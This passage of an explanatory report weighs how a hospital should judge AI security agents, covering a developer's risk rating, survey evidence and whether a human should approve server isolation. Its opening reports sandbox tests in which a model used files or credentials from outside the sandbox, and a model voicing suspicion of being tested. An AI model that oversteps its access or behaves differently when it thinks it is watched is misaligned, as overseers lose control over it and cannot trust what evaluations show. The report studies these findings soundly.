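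In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

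A hospital also cannot compare a "low" rating with a limit such as once in 20 years, because "low" is not a rate. The rating covers the risk that the model does something seriously unsafe. It doesn't cover an ordinary misreading of a log, which is the more likely way for a hospital to lose a server.

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, though its October review relied only on the company's own document. In November, METR said the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This shows that outside reviewers with access to internal data can find errors in a developer's report, though it doesn't show that the rating for Mythos 5.2 is wrong, since it concerns a different question and model. A customer has no such access and should treat the rating as a reason to start testing, not as a substitute for it.

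### What practitioners report

Most organizations that use AI for security have no research staff, and the main evidence about their experience comes from surveys. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical* reports on a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. The article names no sponsor. Of those surveyed, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, well above the share a year earlier. Common complaints were false alarms, trouble recognizing new threats, and confident but wrong answers.

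The respondents were fairly comfortable letting AI classify threats and decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real, which the hospital's agent would have to do.

*Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) describes surveys of about 450 professionals by Cobalt, which sells penetration testing. The share of organizations relying entirely on automated AI testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and 78% of respondents said fully automated tools had missed critical flaws. Cobalt profits when customers decide they still need human testers, just as SANS profits when customers decide their staff need training.

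Even a neutral survey of opinions would be weak evidence of how often AI fails, because people who constantly use a very good tool can give the same answers as people who use a poor one less often. In the SANS survey, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. An error rate of about 1 in 90 would produce that result if each had used 100 pieces of guidance that year, but so would a rate of about 1 in 2,300 if each had used ten every working day.

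A third of the practitioners surveyed reported no errors from AI, while 9% said it had misdirected them more than 20 times. If everyone had the same tools and used them equally, almost nobody would reach 20 when a third had none. Practitioners' experience must therefore vary greatly, and an average failure rate would describe few of them.

People can also report only the mistakes they notice. A false alarm is obvious once someone investigates it, but an analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict may never find out. Active use of AI rose from half of practitioners to 78% in a year, so complaints would probably have increased even if the tools had improved. The surveys are better evidence of what practitioners will let AI do, which roughly matches the official advice.

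### Fast automation or narrow authority

Some security professionals think this caution is dangerous. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and remove threats at machine speed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) confirms that attackers use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them on a larger scale. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told Help Net Security about an intrusion in which the attacker went from exploring a network to moving between machines within minutes, a step that normally takes long enough for defenders to catch up.

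The hospital's plan requires human approval before a critical server is isolated, but its own figures support removing that step. Suppose two of the 20 real attacks each year hit critical servers, and approvers behave like the analysts in Microsoft's trial, who rejected 46% of wrong "malicious" verdicts but also 12% of correct ones. Approval would then prevent one needless isolation about every five years and block one correct isolation about every four years. A ransomware attack that spreads is far worse than a server that is offline for an hour, so under these assumptions the hospital would be safer without the approver, even before counting the delay that approval adds.

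That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent wrongly isolates a server in only 1% of harmless cases. To support that figure from its own events, the hospital would need 300 such cases without an error, which would take seven and a half years. The second is that the approver knows no more than the agent does. This is probably true of an analyst reading the agent's summary at three in the morning. But the person who runs the laboratory server may know that the strange traffic is a backup they started an hour ago, so the agent should call that person first.

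The hospital can also act quickly without giving the agent much power. It could let the agent isolate one critical server at a time, for 15 minutes, while it calls the server's owner. If nobody confirms the attack, the server would reconnect automatically. A mistake would usually interrupt the laboratory's work for 15 minutes, and the agent would still respond to a real attack within seconds. But an intruder who learned about the time limit could wait for the server to reconnect, so the hospital would need someone who reliably answers the phone at night.
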